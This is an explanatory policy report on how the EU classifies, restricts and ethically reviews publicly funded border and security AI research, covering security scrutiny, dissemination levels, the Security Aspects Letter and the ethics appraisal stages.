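# Oversight of Publicly Funded Dual-Use AI Research Whose Results Are Kept Confidential

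## What restricted security AI research is and who should check it

Restricted security AI research is publicly funded AI research for border control, policing or defence whose results the public cannot read, or can read only in part. The European Union gave more than €250 million to 49 border-technology projects between 2014 and 2022, according to *No Access to Border Tech* by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making. AlgorithmWatch spent 18 months examining more than 20 EU-funded projects on borders and migration, but could not access most of the results. The projects' subjects included biometric identification, emotion recognition, risk assessment and drones. In one case the funder released a project's grant agreement with 170 pages redacted.

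Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because publishing a report on a coastal radar's blind spots would help smugglers. But the same report might hold the only evidence that the radar's software flags one group of boats more often than others for no good reason. Biologists have faced a similar problem for longer, and their field has its own rules for research that others could misuse.

### Two meanings of "dual-use"

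Writers on this research call much of it "dual-use", a term they use in two senses. In the civil–military sense, dual-use research produces results that serve both civil and military ends. Export control uses this sense when it requires a licence to send abroad certain civil goods, software or technology that a foreign army or weapons programme could use. The European Commission's *White Paper on options for enhancing support for research and development* (2024) also uses it. In the benefit–harm sense, the results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, whoever the user is. This is the usual sense in biology, and Miami University's *Dual use research*, a page of guidance for its researchers, refers to "benevolent and malevolent purposes".

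The two senses of "dual-use" overlap a lot, which is probably why people confuse them. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which in the 1990s applied it to technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. That usage combined both senses, but in ordinary cases one can apply without the other. An army that uses a rescue drone to find its own wounded puts a civil tool to military use without harming anyone, while a police force that uses face recognition to follow journalists does harm with a tool that stays in civil hands. Export controls cover some harmful civil uses too. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)27* (2024) lists internal repression and serious human-rights violations among the misuses that the controls aim to prevent.

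In EU funding, the civil–military sense of "dual-use" determines who may apply. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021–27, funds only research that focuses exclusively on civil applications, while a separate European Defence Fund pays for military research. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, this separation has begun to weaken. A December 2025 regulation made an exception for the European Innovation Council (EIC) Accelerator, which backs start-ups. *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (EUbusiness, June 2026) reports that small companies whose AI has both civil and defence applications can now apply to the Accelerator for grants of up to €2.5 million and equity investments of up to €30 million.

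The next programme, for 2028–34, may go much further. The Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) adds "dual-use by design" to the programme's general principles, meaning that researchers consider civil and military applications from the start. In its analysis of the Council text, the European University Association (EUA, 2026) warns that dual-use work could then appear in any part of the programme, and asks instead for clearly identified calls with strong safeguards. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reported in November that a committee of the European Parliament had adopted its position, with negotiations still to come.

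A yes-or-no label may be the wrong way to classify this research. CESAER's *A dual-use research & innovation framework for Europe* (2026) accepts such labels for export law but rejects them for running research programmes, arguing that every advanced technology in a strategic field has some relevance to defence. CESAER, an association of universities of science and technology, would instead grade projects along a spectrum. The civil-only rule has not kept civil and military research separate. AlgorithmWatch found projects under it that listed military bodies among their possible users.

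### Consortia, deliverables and restriction

A consortium of companies, universities and public authorities carries out each of these EU projects. Its members apply together and share the grant. They must give the funder a set of deliverables, which are the reports, datasets, prototypes and other outputs named in the grant agreement. The European Research Executive Agency (REA) manages the grants and answers requests for project documents.

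Project deliverables include more than technical reports. *Flexible system extending automated border surveillance by increased situational awareness*, an entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's public database of research results, lists a data management plan and a report on compliance with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Other consortia keep such documents confidential. AlgorithmWatch's *Border Security* describes ARESIBO, a project on augmented reality for border guards, which labelled all its ethics deliverables confidential, including one on setting up an ethics board with independent experts.

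A deliverable is restricted if either the grant agreement or an EU classification level keeps it from the public. The restriction need not cover everything in the document. STEADFAST, a project that the Dutch Research Council partly funds, develops drone swarms for soldiers and first responders. Its first deliverable on ethics and law was written only for the consortium. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) is a version revised for a general audience. This was a fairly easy case because the report reviews literature and contains no test results, but it suggests that a consortium can often separate its ethical analysis from the details that need protection.

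### Three examples

A border risk-scoring tool uses what an authority knows about a traveller, such as documents, route and earlier crossings, to compute a score that determines who faces further questions. One such EU project, TRESPASS, promised border and customs officers "risk-based profiling", according to *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021), an article on the news site digit.site36.net. Suppose one traveller in 10,000 is a smuggler, and the tool catches 90% of smugglers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Among a million travellers it will flag 90 smugglers and about 10,000 innocent people, so more than 99 in every 100 people it flags are innocent. A Horizon Europe call that closed in November 2024, reproduced in DevelopmentAid's *Horizon Europe (2021–2027)*, asked for border control that "reduces false positives". The errors may also affect some nationalities more than others. If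 officers searched certain nationalities more often in the past, they found more offences among them, and a tool that learns from those records will keep sending officers to the same groups. A smuggler who knows how the score works can also arrange to get a low one.

A surveillance drone swarm consists of many small aircraft that each follow simple local rules and together cover a large area. The EU project ROBORDER worked on swarms of unmanned vehicles for border patrol. An opponent could jam or take control of such a swarm. A swarm that can search a flood plain for survivors can also be used to follow a demonstration. Longo points to less visible failures. Operators tend to be blamed when something goes wrong, even though software has already filtered and ranked what they see. In a disaster, rescuers may miss people whom the sensors register poorly.

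A tool for analysing seized data sorts the messages, photographs and contacts that police find on confiscated phones and computers, and draws links between people. It may misread slang as a threat, or connect a suspect's landlord or doctor to a crime because their numbers recur in the call list. Every seized phone also holds the private messages of people whom nobody suspects. Someone who stole the tool could use it to search other people's files, or study what it misses. Prototypes of such tools do not always stay in the laboratory. *Following the roadmap*, by Statewatch, an organisation that monitors civil liberties in Europe, quotes a working group at the EU's database agency that wants to "operationalise the research available on AI" for border guards, police and migration officers.

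### Safety harms and rights harms

These examples involve two kinds of harm. Safety and misuse harms arise when a tool fails, when someone steals it, or when a hostile user uses it or the knowledge behind it to harm others. Rights harms are discrimination, excessive surveillance and wrongful suspicion, and they can arise even when a lawful user is using the tool and it works as its makers intended.

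EU procedure makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's guidance note *Potential misuse of research* (2021) tells applicants to use a Security Issues Table for work that criminals or terrorists could adapt and an Ethics Issues Table for misuse without a security dimension. For research that could affect human rights, the note singles out surveillance technologies and new ways of gathering and merging data, which covers all three examples above. The tables fit these examples only loosely, however, because both concern misuse, and a risk score that wrongly flags 10,000 people in normal operation is not obviously misuse.

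Publishing security research can increase the risk of an attack, but it usually makes discrimination easier to detect. The guidance note gives the example of a team that tests security at several airports. Its findings help the airports close the gaps, but they could also help someone plan an attack. A traveller whom officers take aside sees only one decision and cannot tell whether it is part of a discriminatory pattern. To find such a pattern, somebody has to compare error rates between groups, using the test results and the method behind them.

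*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that computer-security researchers have overwhelmingly favoured open work on dual-use tools, meaning those that can be used for benefit or harm, partly because researchers must study the tools to find the harms and learn how to reduce them. That experience only partly applies to security AI, because a software company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, whereas an airport may need years to rebuild a checkpoint. Publication can also directly infringe people's rights, most clearly if the document contains messages from seized phones.

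The harder cases are documents that matter for both public scrutiny and security. A single test report may give the error rates for each nationality, which the public has good reason to see, and the threshold at which the system raises an alarm, which could help a smuggler avoid detection. The guidance note already suggests publishing only part of the results, using dummy data, or limiting access to the sensitive part to people with security clearance.

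### Three reasons for withholding a document

REA mostly gives three reasons for a refusal: public security, commercial interests and personal privacy. In *Automating EU Borders, Broken Checks and Balances*, Chiusi (2024) reports being given all three when asking about ROBORDER. Each reason is meant to protect different people from different harms, so a remedy that works for one may not help with another.

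The worry with public security is that a single hostile reader is enough to do harm. AlgorithmWatch's *Automation on the Move* quotes REA's director, Marc Tachelet, as replying that the use cases and methodology of the maritime surveillance project SEAGUARD could "expose vulnerabilities in security infrastructures". That may well be true of some pages, but it is harder to believe of the headings and the list of deliverables, which REA had also blacked out. An outsider cannot test the claim line by line, but a reader with security clearance and no stake in the project could. The material may also become less sensitive once the authorities have repaired the weakness or retired the equipment, so a fixed date for reviewing the decision to withhold it would help.

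Commercial secrecy protects a company from its competitors. Disclosure mostly costs the company money, which can be weighed against other interests. EU access law allows disclosure when an overriding public interest outweighs commercial interests, but this test does not apply to public security or privacy. AlgorithmWatch wants the test's threshold to be much lower. A funder could also avoid much of the conflict by stating in the call for proposals which results it will publish, so that companies know before they apply. Some claims of commercial secrecy look weak. REA withheld even the ethics report of iBorderCtrl, a border-control project, as commercial information, according to Patrick Breyer's *Transparency complaint against secret EU surveillance research "iBorderCtrl"*.

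Privacy protects identifiable people, so the usual remedy is to remove their names and release the rest. In response to Chiusi's request, however, REA withheld both the names and the affiliations of the project's ethics reviewers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers were independent. Publishing a signed declaration of interests without the name would partly address this. Where the personal data is the substance of the document, as in a dataset from seized phones, removing names is not enough, and invented data or supervised access makes more sense.

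### The possible checkers

The funder receives the deliverables and can reduce or end a grant when a consortium breaks its obligations. Ethics reviewers examine proposals, and some running projects, for harm to people and their rights. Security reviewers decide which information needs protection, not whether the tool is fair or works. Auditors check how the money is spent. The draft rules for 2028–34 (Council of the EU, 2026) would require recipients to give the Commission, the European Court of Auditors and the EU's anti-fraud office access to protect the Union's financial interests. Courts can overturn a refusal to release documents, but only if someone sues, as Breyer did over iBorderCtrl while a member of the European Parliament.

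The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU bodies and can recommend changes but not impose them. Parliaments pass the budgets and rules, and can commission studies. The latest study on dual-use technology for the European Parliament, previewed in November in the European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026), argues mainly for more funding and faster commercialisation. Journalists and civil-society groups request documents and compare them with what they find at the border. People affected by a system know what happened to them, but often don't know that a system was involved. AlgorithmWatch proposes making them formal stakeholders in the research. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) suggests adding boards to review the civil and military implications of AI projects, modelled on those for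 biosafety and human-subjects research.

Whether any of these arrangements works depends on whether the funder can know what a tool does, how it fails and whom it harms, and whether the public can verify that the funder knows. The first does not guarantee the second, since an agency may read a damning test report carefully and still leave outsiders no way to tell that it did.

The funder offers little information on how results are used after a project ends. Chiusi (2025), in *The EU Spends Big on Border Tech*, asked REA, the EU's research agency, for documents on how border projects had used their results. REA replied that it held none, that it knew of none in other EU institutions, and that it had no legal duty to keep track. Yet the model grant agreement expects consortium members to make their best effort to exploit results within four years of a project's end, and some evidently do.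 Researchers from the Border Violence Monitoring Network found outputs of two EU projects, ANDROMEDA and NESTOR, in use at the Evros river in Greece. A 2022 report for the Commission's home affairs department counted more than 50 examples of successful uptake, citing internal documentation, which is hard to reconcile with REA's reply. The Commission may therefore know more than REA does, but Chiusi could not establish that from outside.

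## How EU-funded results become restricted

In an EU-funded project, decisions about what the public may read are mostly made before the deliverables are written. Applicants propose a dissemination level for each deliverable in their funding application. Officials and national security experts can then change these levels, and the final levels become part of the grant agreement.

The EU calls this procedure the security appraisal, and it applies to everything that Horizon Europe funds. *Security Appraisal Procedure* (Chondrogianni, 2021) describes a self-assessment by the applicant, a review before the parties sign the grant agreement, and checks during or after the project. Chondrogianni worked on the appraisal as a legal officer at DG HOME, the Commission's department for migration and home affairs. During the previous programme, Horizon 2020, the Commission checked only proposals under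 topics that it had marked in advance as security-sensitive, according to *Security Scrutiny*, Innovation Israel's guide for applicants.

### From application to grant agreement

Every applicant fills in the Security Issues Table, a set of yes-or-no questions about classified information, possible misuse of the results, and national security restrictions or other security issues. The proposal must not contain classified information. Martínez-Garcia (2023) tells Spanish applicants in *Apectos de Seguridad e información confidencial* that the online system does not let them include any. The people who later judge how sensitive a project is therefore work from an unclassified description of it.

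The next step depends on whether the Commission has flagged the topic as security-sensitive in the work programme, the document that announces its calls. According to *Security Appraisal*, a DG HOME presentation (Misiak, 2026), most topics in "Civil Security for Society", the part of Horizon Europe that funds border and police technology, carry this flag. Applicants under a flagged topic must complete a longer security section. If their proposal scores well enough for funding, it goes straight to the national experts.

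Under other topics, a proposal goes through two screenings before it can reach the experts. The funder's staff pre-screen it if the applicant answered yes to any question, or if the staff noticed a problem even though the applicant answered no throughout. DG HOME then screens the same proposals and decides which ones need the experts. An applicant who overlooks a risk may therefore avoid security review altogether, unless somebody at the funder notices it. This could easily happen with general-purpose AI, because a team that builds software to count shoppers may not think of it as a tool for following a crowd.

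Experts from the member states carry out the stage called security scrutiny. According to Martínez-Garcia, the Security Scrutiny Group had 58 experts in 2023, who usually worked for a national security authority or a ministry such as home affairs. They look for security concerns, assess whether the project will use or produce sensitive or classified information, and check whether the applicant has dealt with it properly. They do not evaluate the science again.

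Chondrogianni and Misiak give preventing misuse as the purpose of scrutiny. A later Commission presentation, *Security Appraisal Procedure* (2025), defines the scope more narrowly, as protecting EU classified information (EUCI), with "no ethics assessment, no dual-use". "Dual-use" here presumably refers to combined civil and military use, since the presentation also lists misuse among the appraisal's objectives. Questions about fundamental rights go to a parallel ethics appraisal.

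The experts' background probably biases the result towards restriction. An expert may work for a home affairs ministry that also runs the border police who want the tool. Experts may also have to answer for letting details of a radar's blind spot be published, while hardly anyone notices a report that was restricted unnecessarily. Spain's National Security Office, whose advice Martínez-Garcia reproduces, tells participants to classify neither too much nor too little. But in the procedure as Chondrogianni describes it, nobody is responsible for arguing for publication.

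If the experts find no concern, the grant agreement needs no security section. In this field, they probably set conditions more often. They can limit who receives a deliverable, classify it, or require the consortium to appoint a security officer or an advisory board. They can also ask for staff training or a change to the scope of part of the work. All these conditions become contractual obligations. The funder must reject a proposal if its information is too sensitive, or if the applicants lack the skills or authorisations to handle it. Horizon Europe cannot fund work at the highest classification level, TRÈS SECRET UE, so the funder must always reject such proposals.

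### The Security Aspects Letter and the classification guide

A project that will use or produce classified information needs a Security Aspects Letter, the part of its grant agreement that sets its security requirements. The Commission's standard form, EU Grants' *Information on Security Issues (Security Section)* (2022), includes the letter's full text. Applicants fill in which partners need security clearance for their premises and which need it for their staff. All partners must follow the instructions of their national security authorities and have a plan for protecting the information in an emergency. A serious failure to comply can end the grant.

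The letter also requires researchers to get the funder's written consent before using material they produced on its behalf for anything beyond the grant. For example, a university team would need this consent to reuse test data in a journal article.

The Security Classification Guide, an appendix to the letter, specifies who may see which documents. One table lists the existing classified documents the project will use and the permission to use them. The other lists every classified deliverable the project will produce, with its classification level, its date and each organisation's role. An organisation may be the main contributor, a contributor, a reader only, or a "blind contributor", which supplies material for a deliverable but must not have access to it. A consortium partner not listed for a deliverable may not read it either.

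An organisation outside the consortium can also be given access to a document if the guide gives the reason it needs access and how it plans to use the document. The form does not limit this to police forces and ministries. In principle, a data protection authority or an equality body could be given a classified test report this way, although someone would have to propose it and the funder would have to agree.

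Projects with classified information also need a project security officer, who makes sure that everyone follows the handling rules, and a security advisory board. The board reads deliverables throughout the project and proposes that the funder classify or declassify them. It must have an odd number of members, at least three, all with an appropriate clearance. They are either representatives of the future users or external reviewers who know the field's security issues. EU Grants does not require any of them to know about discrimination or privacy.

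### The dissemination levels

A deliverable can be public (PU), sensitive (SEN) or classified. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) defines four levels of classification, based on how much harm unauthorised disclosure could do.

| Level | When it applies | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public (PU) | The information needs no protection | Anyone |
| Sensitive (SEN) | The information must stay confidential for commercial, security or other reasons, but is not classified | Those whom the grant agreement allows |
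| RESTREINT UE | Disclosure could be disadvantageous to the interests of the EU or a member state | People who need the information for their work and have had a security briefing |
| CONFIDENTIEL UE | Disclosure could harm their essential interests | The same, but only with a security clearance |
| SECRET UE | Disclosure could seriously harm their essential interests | The same, with a clearance for this level |
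| TRÈS SECRET UE | Disclosure could cause exceptionally grave prejudice to their essential interests | Not applicable, because Horizon Europe cannot fund it |

Misiak's definition of SEN includes trade secrets, results that await a patent and information that could help criminals. Security-sensitive material has stricter rules, and only the consortium, the Commission and approved recipients who need it may read it. EU Grants keeps a separate table for security-sensitive deliverables and tells applicants to leave commercial secrets out of it. The funder can therefore tell whether a SEN report is closed for security or commercial reasons, but an outsider who sees only the SEN label cannot. This distinction decides whether an overriding public interest could count in favour of disclosure.

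The test for RESTREINT UE, "disadvantageous to the interests" of a member state, is loose. Read literally, it could cover a report that embarrasses the state's government. Misiak gives a narrower example, information that could make it harder to maintain the operational effectiveness or security of a state's forces. For CONFIDENTIEL UE, the example is actual damage to that effectiveness, or to valuable security or intelligence operations. For SECRET UE, it is a threat to life, or serious harm to public order or to individual security and liberty.

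The step from RESTREINT to CONFIDENTIEL matters most for outside review. In principle, nobody needs a clearance to read RESTREINT material, although some member states require one under national law. At CONFIDENTIEL and above, a national authority must investigate the loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability of each reader, including outside experts whom the funder hires for checks, reviews or audits. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2021/259* (2021), these experts cannot get a contract until they have their clearance, and the funder must arrange the vetting at least six months before the contract begins. A specialist in algorithmic discrimination who has never worked for a government would rarely have a clearance already.

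Researchers from outside the EU can handle classified deliverables only if their country or organisation has a suitable security agreement or arrangement with the EU. The form lists agreements with the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and Ukraine, among others. Partners without one can still join the project and work on its unclassified parts.

### Who can change a level, and when a restriction ends

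The applicant proposes the classification levels, but the scrutiny report sets them, and the funder must approve the guide before it signs the grant. The consortium cannot later lower a level, even for a report it wrote, without the originator's written consent. The originator is the authority under which the information was created, which for research grants is normally the funder.

The European Research Executive Agency (REA) manages many of the grants on behalf of Commission departments. For these grants, the European Commission's 2021 decision lets the department that delegated the work determine the classification, and that department may also hold the originator's rights. REA can therefore have a classified report in its files without the power to declassify it.

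Restrictions can change during a project or after it ends. According to the 2025 *Security Appraisal Procedure*, DG HOME assesses requests to change a level or give someone new access, and involves the project officers and the advisory board. The same presentation mentions revising deliverables from projects that have ended. For SEN deliverables with a security restriction, the consortium needs the funder's formal written approval to change the list.

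Classification can lapse, but slowly. Under the European Commission's 2015 decision, the originator of a document should state at its creation, where possible, a date or event after which the classification level can be lowered. If the originator has not done so, Commission departments must regularly review the classified information they originated, at least every five years for registered documents. RESTREINT documents that originated in the Commission lose their classification automatically after 30 years, by which time the camera or software that a report describes would be largely obsolete.

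The five-year review may not cover RESTREINT reports, because the decision's special registration for security purposes starts at CONFIDENTIEL. These reports may instead depend on the vaguer duty of "regular" review, even though they are the least sensitive classified reports and the most likely to become harmless early. For SEN deliverables, the security table in the standard form has columns for the title, lead partner, production date and authorised readers, but none for the date the restriction ends.

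None of the official presentations on the procedure gives the share of deliverables that end up restricted. Martínez-Garcia reproduces only a count for classified programmes in general, where a classification guide may list 30 or 40 deliverables, and in one case 832, each with its own possible level. The Commission should be able to calculate the share easily, since consortia enter a dissemination level for every deliverable. It could publish the totals for PU, SEN and each classified level without revealing what any document contains.

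### A hypothetical border-surveillance project

In a hypothetical project, a company, a university and a national border authority receive a grant to develop software for a stretch of land border. The software combines camera and drone images with radar signals, detects moving people, and ranks the alarms so that guards know which to check first. Such a project could fit the 2026 topic "Advanced border surveillance and situational awareness" in the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 6. Civil Security for Society* (2025). Martínez-Garcia's list of potentially sensitive subjects includes both border security and intelligent surveillance.

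| Deliverable | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | RESTREINT UE | Lists the places where today's sensors fail and how guards cover the gaps |
| 2. Model design | SEN | Describes a method that the company wants to patent, and the features that raise an alarm |
| 3. Test results | CONFIDENTIEL UE | Gives detection rates for a real site by hour and weather, so a smuggler could choose when to cross |
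| 4. Ethics report | CONFIDENTIEL UE | Reproduces a table from the test results |
| 5. Public summary | PU | Explains the aims and general approach without real locations or thresholds |

National experts could reasonably choose other levels. They might put the test results at RESTREINT if the trial took place on a training ground, or classify the model design if it shows how to fool the detector. The subject of the ethics report, whether the system treats people fairly, is not secret. But assessing fairness requires describing what the software reacts to, how guards use the ranking, and how often it is wrong about different groups.

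Suppose the report has 40 pages, and two of them reproduce a CONFIDENTIEL table of false alarms for each group, with the test site and the alarm threshold. Under the European Commission's 2015 decision, a document must be classified at least as highly as its most highly classified part. The whole report is therefore CONFIDENTIEL, including the 38 pages about consent, data protection and the law. The funder could then show it only to outside reviewers with a clearance, and even the university's ethicists might not see all the evidence. If the guide lists the university as a blind contributor to the test results, its staff could suggest which groups to compare but would not learn what the comparison showed.

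The consortium could avoid most of this. The same decision requires authors to arrange a document, as far as possible, so that readers can easily identify and detach the parts with different levels. EU Grants also allows a consortium to divide one deliverable in this way. The 38 pages could be public and the table could go into a classified annex. The false-alarm rates for each group might also be publishable without the site and the threshold. Misiak recommends similar methods for sensitive information, such as giving less detail or using a fake scenario.

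But separation takes work, and the people who would have to do it gain little from it. The qualification "as far as possible" also gives a busy consortium an excuse not to do it. Applicants can also restrict an ethics report that has no classified content by marking it SEN because it describes a prototype. Technical detail does not explain every case, however. The ARESIBO project also kept confidential a report on setting up an ethics board, although such a report hardly needs to describe the system.

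### Opening civil research funds to military work

Misiak's examples of harm at the RESTREINT and CONFIDENTIEL levels both refer to the effectiveness of a state's forces. Few civil projects produce results that bear on this, but a project for an army often will, since its test results show how well the army's equipment works. The EU now wants its civil research programme to fund more work with military uses, which could increase the amount of classified research even if the classification rules stay the same.

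Much of the supporters' case comes from an expert group led by Manuel Heitor, which reported in September 2024. The Council of the EU's *EU research and innovation for dual use, security and defence* (2025), a paper for a meeting of research ministers, summarises the group's reasoning. The group argued that nearly all research is dual-use, because technologies such as AI and drones are useful almost everywhere and a modern army needs almost every kind of research, including on nutrition. Strictly separating civil and military research therefore makes little sense. The group also argued that, since military budgets are rising anyway, Europe should try to get innovation out of the increase.

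The group is probably right that a funder cannot divide technologies into civil and military ones, but a funder chooses projects, which are easier to tell apart. A nutrition study for hospitals and one for soldiers may use the same methods but have different partners, users and reasons for keeping results secret. If almost everything is dual-use, that label also cannot justify restricting a particular report.

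The Commission largely followed the group. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, dated 16 July 2025, would give Horizon Europe about €175 billion for 2028–34 and allow it to support dual-use projects. The programme would go further in the European Innovation Council (EIC), where it could fund critical technologies "with focus on defence applications", an approach the Commission compares to that of DARPA, the US military's research agency. A separate defence research programme would be part of the European Competitiveness Fund, a new fund for industry.

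Research ministers supported the change in September 2025 but wanted to limit it, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. The paper for their meeting described the matter as sensitive and listed the handling of sensitive data among the points to consider.

The EU acted before 2028. On 16 December 2025, the Parliament approved the exception for the EIC Accelerator as part of a wider defence package, by 519 votes to 119 with 25 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament validates interinstitutional agreement on ‘mini-omnibus’ of legislative amendments* (2025). In a summary, the Parliament describes the change as "controlled support" for dual-use research. The EIC's €100 million defence call followed in June 2026. The €115 million AGILE programme is part of the same shift towards defence. Both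 sums are small compared with what the next programme could spend.

The Council of the EU agreed its position on 26 June 2026. According to a Council note, it kept the EIC's defence funding but capped it at a share of the budget for Pillar III, the innovation part of the programme. The Commission proposed about €38.8 billion for Pillar III, so even a 5% cap would allow roughly €1.9 billion.

The universities object mainly to projects with only a military purpose. EUA calls these a significant departure from the programme's civilian focus, even with a cap. For dual-use work, it worries mostly about legal certainty, especially in Pillar I, which funds basic science. A researcher applying for a grant in mathematics or linguistics should be able to know in advance whether military conditions could apply. EUA also accepts that some research needs better protection, but wants the measures to address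 genuine risks without burdening international cooperation. These objections concern the programme's character more than access to its results. But the separate, clearly identified calls that EUA wants would also help with access, because outsiders could see where military work begins and compare how much is restricted in military and non-military calls.

### The draft law in December 2026

The next programme's rules are still under negotiation, so neither the wider use of civil funds after 2027 nor its safeguards are law yet. As of June, the Parliament's industry and research committee planned to vote on 10 September, and the full Parliament between 5 and 8 October. The Brussels Times reported the committee's vote only in November, so the timetable has probably slipped by about two months.

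Christian Ehler, who leads the Parliament's work on the regulation, welcomed the Council's agreement and saw common ground on the independence of the European Research Council, according to the Austrian research portal era.gv.at (2026). Science|Business' *Partial agreement on the next Horizon Europe sets Council on collision course*, however, predicted a clash between the Council and the Parliament. Funding for the next Horizon Europe depends on the EU's overall budget for 2028–34. An early proposal from the Cypriot presidency of the Council would have cut that funding from €175 billion to €167.9 billion.

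The current regulation provides for the security self-assessment and scrutiny in its own article on security. The Commission's draft for 2028–34 has few rules of its own on classified results and applies an article on classified and sensitive information from the Competitiveness Fund regulation. The secrecy rules for a civil research project would then come from a law on industrial policy. Anyone who wants a limit on how long restrictions last, or a duty to publish the ethical part of a report, would also have to seek it in that law.

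The draft keeps the principle that research should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", but adds new grounds for restricting results. Work programmes, calls and grant agreements could, for policy reasons including economic security, adjust the duty to make results public. The Council's text adds an article on research security, which could bring further requirements for results. A funder could then withhold a document because a foreign competitor might benefit from it, even if publication would endanger nobody and the company did not object.

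The European Commission's draft requires all funded work to comply with EU, national and international law, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Applicants would have to submit an ethics self-assessment only in award procedures identified in the work programme. The Commission could therefore require one in every call for border or defence technology, or omit it from some, without a new vote in the Parliament.

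## How the EU funder reviews ethics and fundamental rights

Each Horizon Europe project undergoes an ethics appraisal, alongside the security appraisal, to check whether it respects people's rights. The ethics appraisal starts with the applicants' own account of the ethical problems in their proposal and can continue until the project ends. Most projects pass after a short initial review.

The legal basis for the review is Article 19 of the Horizon Europe regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025). Like the draft for 2028–34, it requires projects to comply with the law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It gives particular weight to proportionality, privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. The funder must reject or terminate any project that is ethically unacceptable. The regulation's article on security allows the funder to end a project that breaks the security rules,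 but does not require it to.

### What applicants must answer

Every applicant fills in an Ethics Issues Table. If any answer is "yes", the applicant also writes a self-assessment explaining how the project will deal with the issue. The questions, listed in the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), require applicants who develop or use AI to state whether the system could discriminate against people, whether it replaces or influences human decisions, and whether it could harm society, for example through mass surveillance. The question about harm to society covers the intended use and "plausible alternative uses".

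The developers of the border risk-scoring tool would have to answer "yes" to all of these questions. They would then have to describe their measures against bias and explain how border guards would keep meaningful control over decisions. In serious or complex cases, they would also need an algorithmic or human-rights impact assessment that extends beyond the tool's deployment. Applicants must also declare any processing of personal data and show that they collect no more than they need.

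According to *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026), applicants divide questions of misuse between the security and ethics tables, and two different groups of reviewers read the answers. A tool for analysing seized phones concerns both groups, and each could easily leave part of the problem to the other.

Military use is no longer a heading in the table. The Horizon 2020 form had separate headings for dual use, in the civil–military sense, and for the exclusive focus on civil applications, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Mechanisms to prevent unethical research and funding* (2020). Horizon Europe makes the civil focus a condition of funding, separate from the table, according to the European Commission's *The Ethics Appraisal Scheme in Horizon Europe* (2021). Military partners can take part under this condition. The Commission's *Guidance note —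 Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021) gives examples of funded projects that involved the Italian defence ministry and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Navies are also eligible, since some do search and rescue or fight crime at sea.

According to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), the self-assessment gives applicants only two sections of at most 5,000 characters each, though they can add an annex. What they write becomes part of the grant agreement and can bind them later.

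### Screening and full assessment

Two ethics experts screen each shortlisted proposal, unless the applicant declared no ethical issues and the funder's staff confirm this themselves. The European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), a set of slides on screening, describes the experts' main task as finding proposals with serious or complex issues, which then go to a full assessment. Statewatch made the slides public in *Research ethics in Horizon Europe*.

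The slides' examples of serious issues fit all three tools introduced earlier. The risk score is automated profiling that makes "probabilistic determinations about individuals". A drone swarm over a demonstration could be surveillance with a blanket or indiscriminate effect, and a tool for seized phones does data-mining and social network analysis.

However, one of the criteria is nearly circular. Surveillance technology counts as serious if it is not necessary or proportionate in a democratic society. A full assessment should establish whether a tool is proportionate, but the tool only gets one if two screeners already suspect that it is not. The slides call the approach "trust-based & risk-based". In borderline cases where the applicant has dealt with the issues well, the screeners should require an adviser or a later check instead of sending the proposal for full assessment.

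Under Horizon 2020, screeners could write specific requirements into the grant. Now only a full assessment can add them, so screeners who are worried about a trial on a real border cannot themselves order the consortium to redesign it.

At least four external experts carry out the full assessment. They can clear the proposal, ask for more information, or clear it with conditions. The European Commission's *HE Programme Guide* (2025) lists regular reports, further documents, changes to the research method and an independent adviser as possible conditions. Conditions due after the project starts become deliverables, so the consortium must submit evidence that it has met them.

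The experts can declare a proposal unacceptable only after a second assessment. The applicant then receives the reasons and can appeal. This protects applicants from a hasty refusal, but it also makes rejection harder than approval, which takes only one assessment.

### Checks after the project starts

The funder can still intervene once the grant is running. The table combines the steps in the programme guide with the numbers of experts given in the two sets of slides.

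| Step | Who carries it out | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The applicant | Commitments in the grant agreement |
| Screening | Two ethics experts, or staff if the applicant declared no issues | Clearance, an adviser, a later check, or a full assessment |
| Full assessment | At least four external experts | Clearance, binding conditions, or rejection after a second assessment |
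| Ethics check | The project officer or an ethics officer, sometimes with experts | Changes to the grant, a smaller grant, or termination |
| Ethics review | Up to five external experts | The same |
| Ethics audit | The Commission, after a substantial breach | The same |

The project officer, who manages the grant for the funder, can start a check when documents are unsatisfactory, when an adviser reports a problem, or when the consortium begins unannounced activities. The experts who assessed the proposal can also recommend a check in advance. People affected by a trial have no formal way to start one, but they can write to the project officer.

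Checks and reviews rely on information from the consortium. Reviewers can invite its members to Brussels and, in an ethics review, visit the site. Commission officials decide whether to reduce or end the grant after hearing the experts' advice. The guide does not mention suspending a project, but it allows "any other appropriate measures" under the grant agreement, which could include suspension.

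### The reviewers

The reviewers are independent of the consortium. Under Horizon 2020, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, experts applied through an open call. The Commission's research department then picked ethics specialists by their CVs, trained them and kept the list from which funders chose. The programme had a budget line for their work. CORDIS's *Ensuring reliability and trust in quality of Research Ethics expertise* puts the number of experts under Horizon Europe at 250 to 300. They cover topics from embryo research to border drones, so probably only a few know how to test a face-recognition system for bias.

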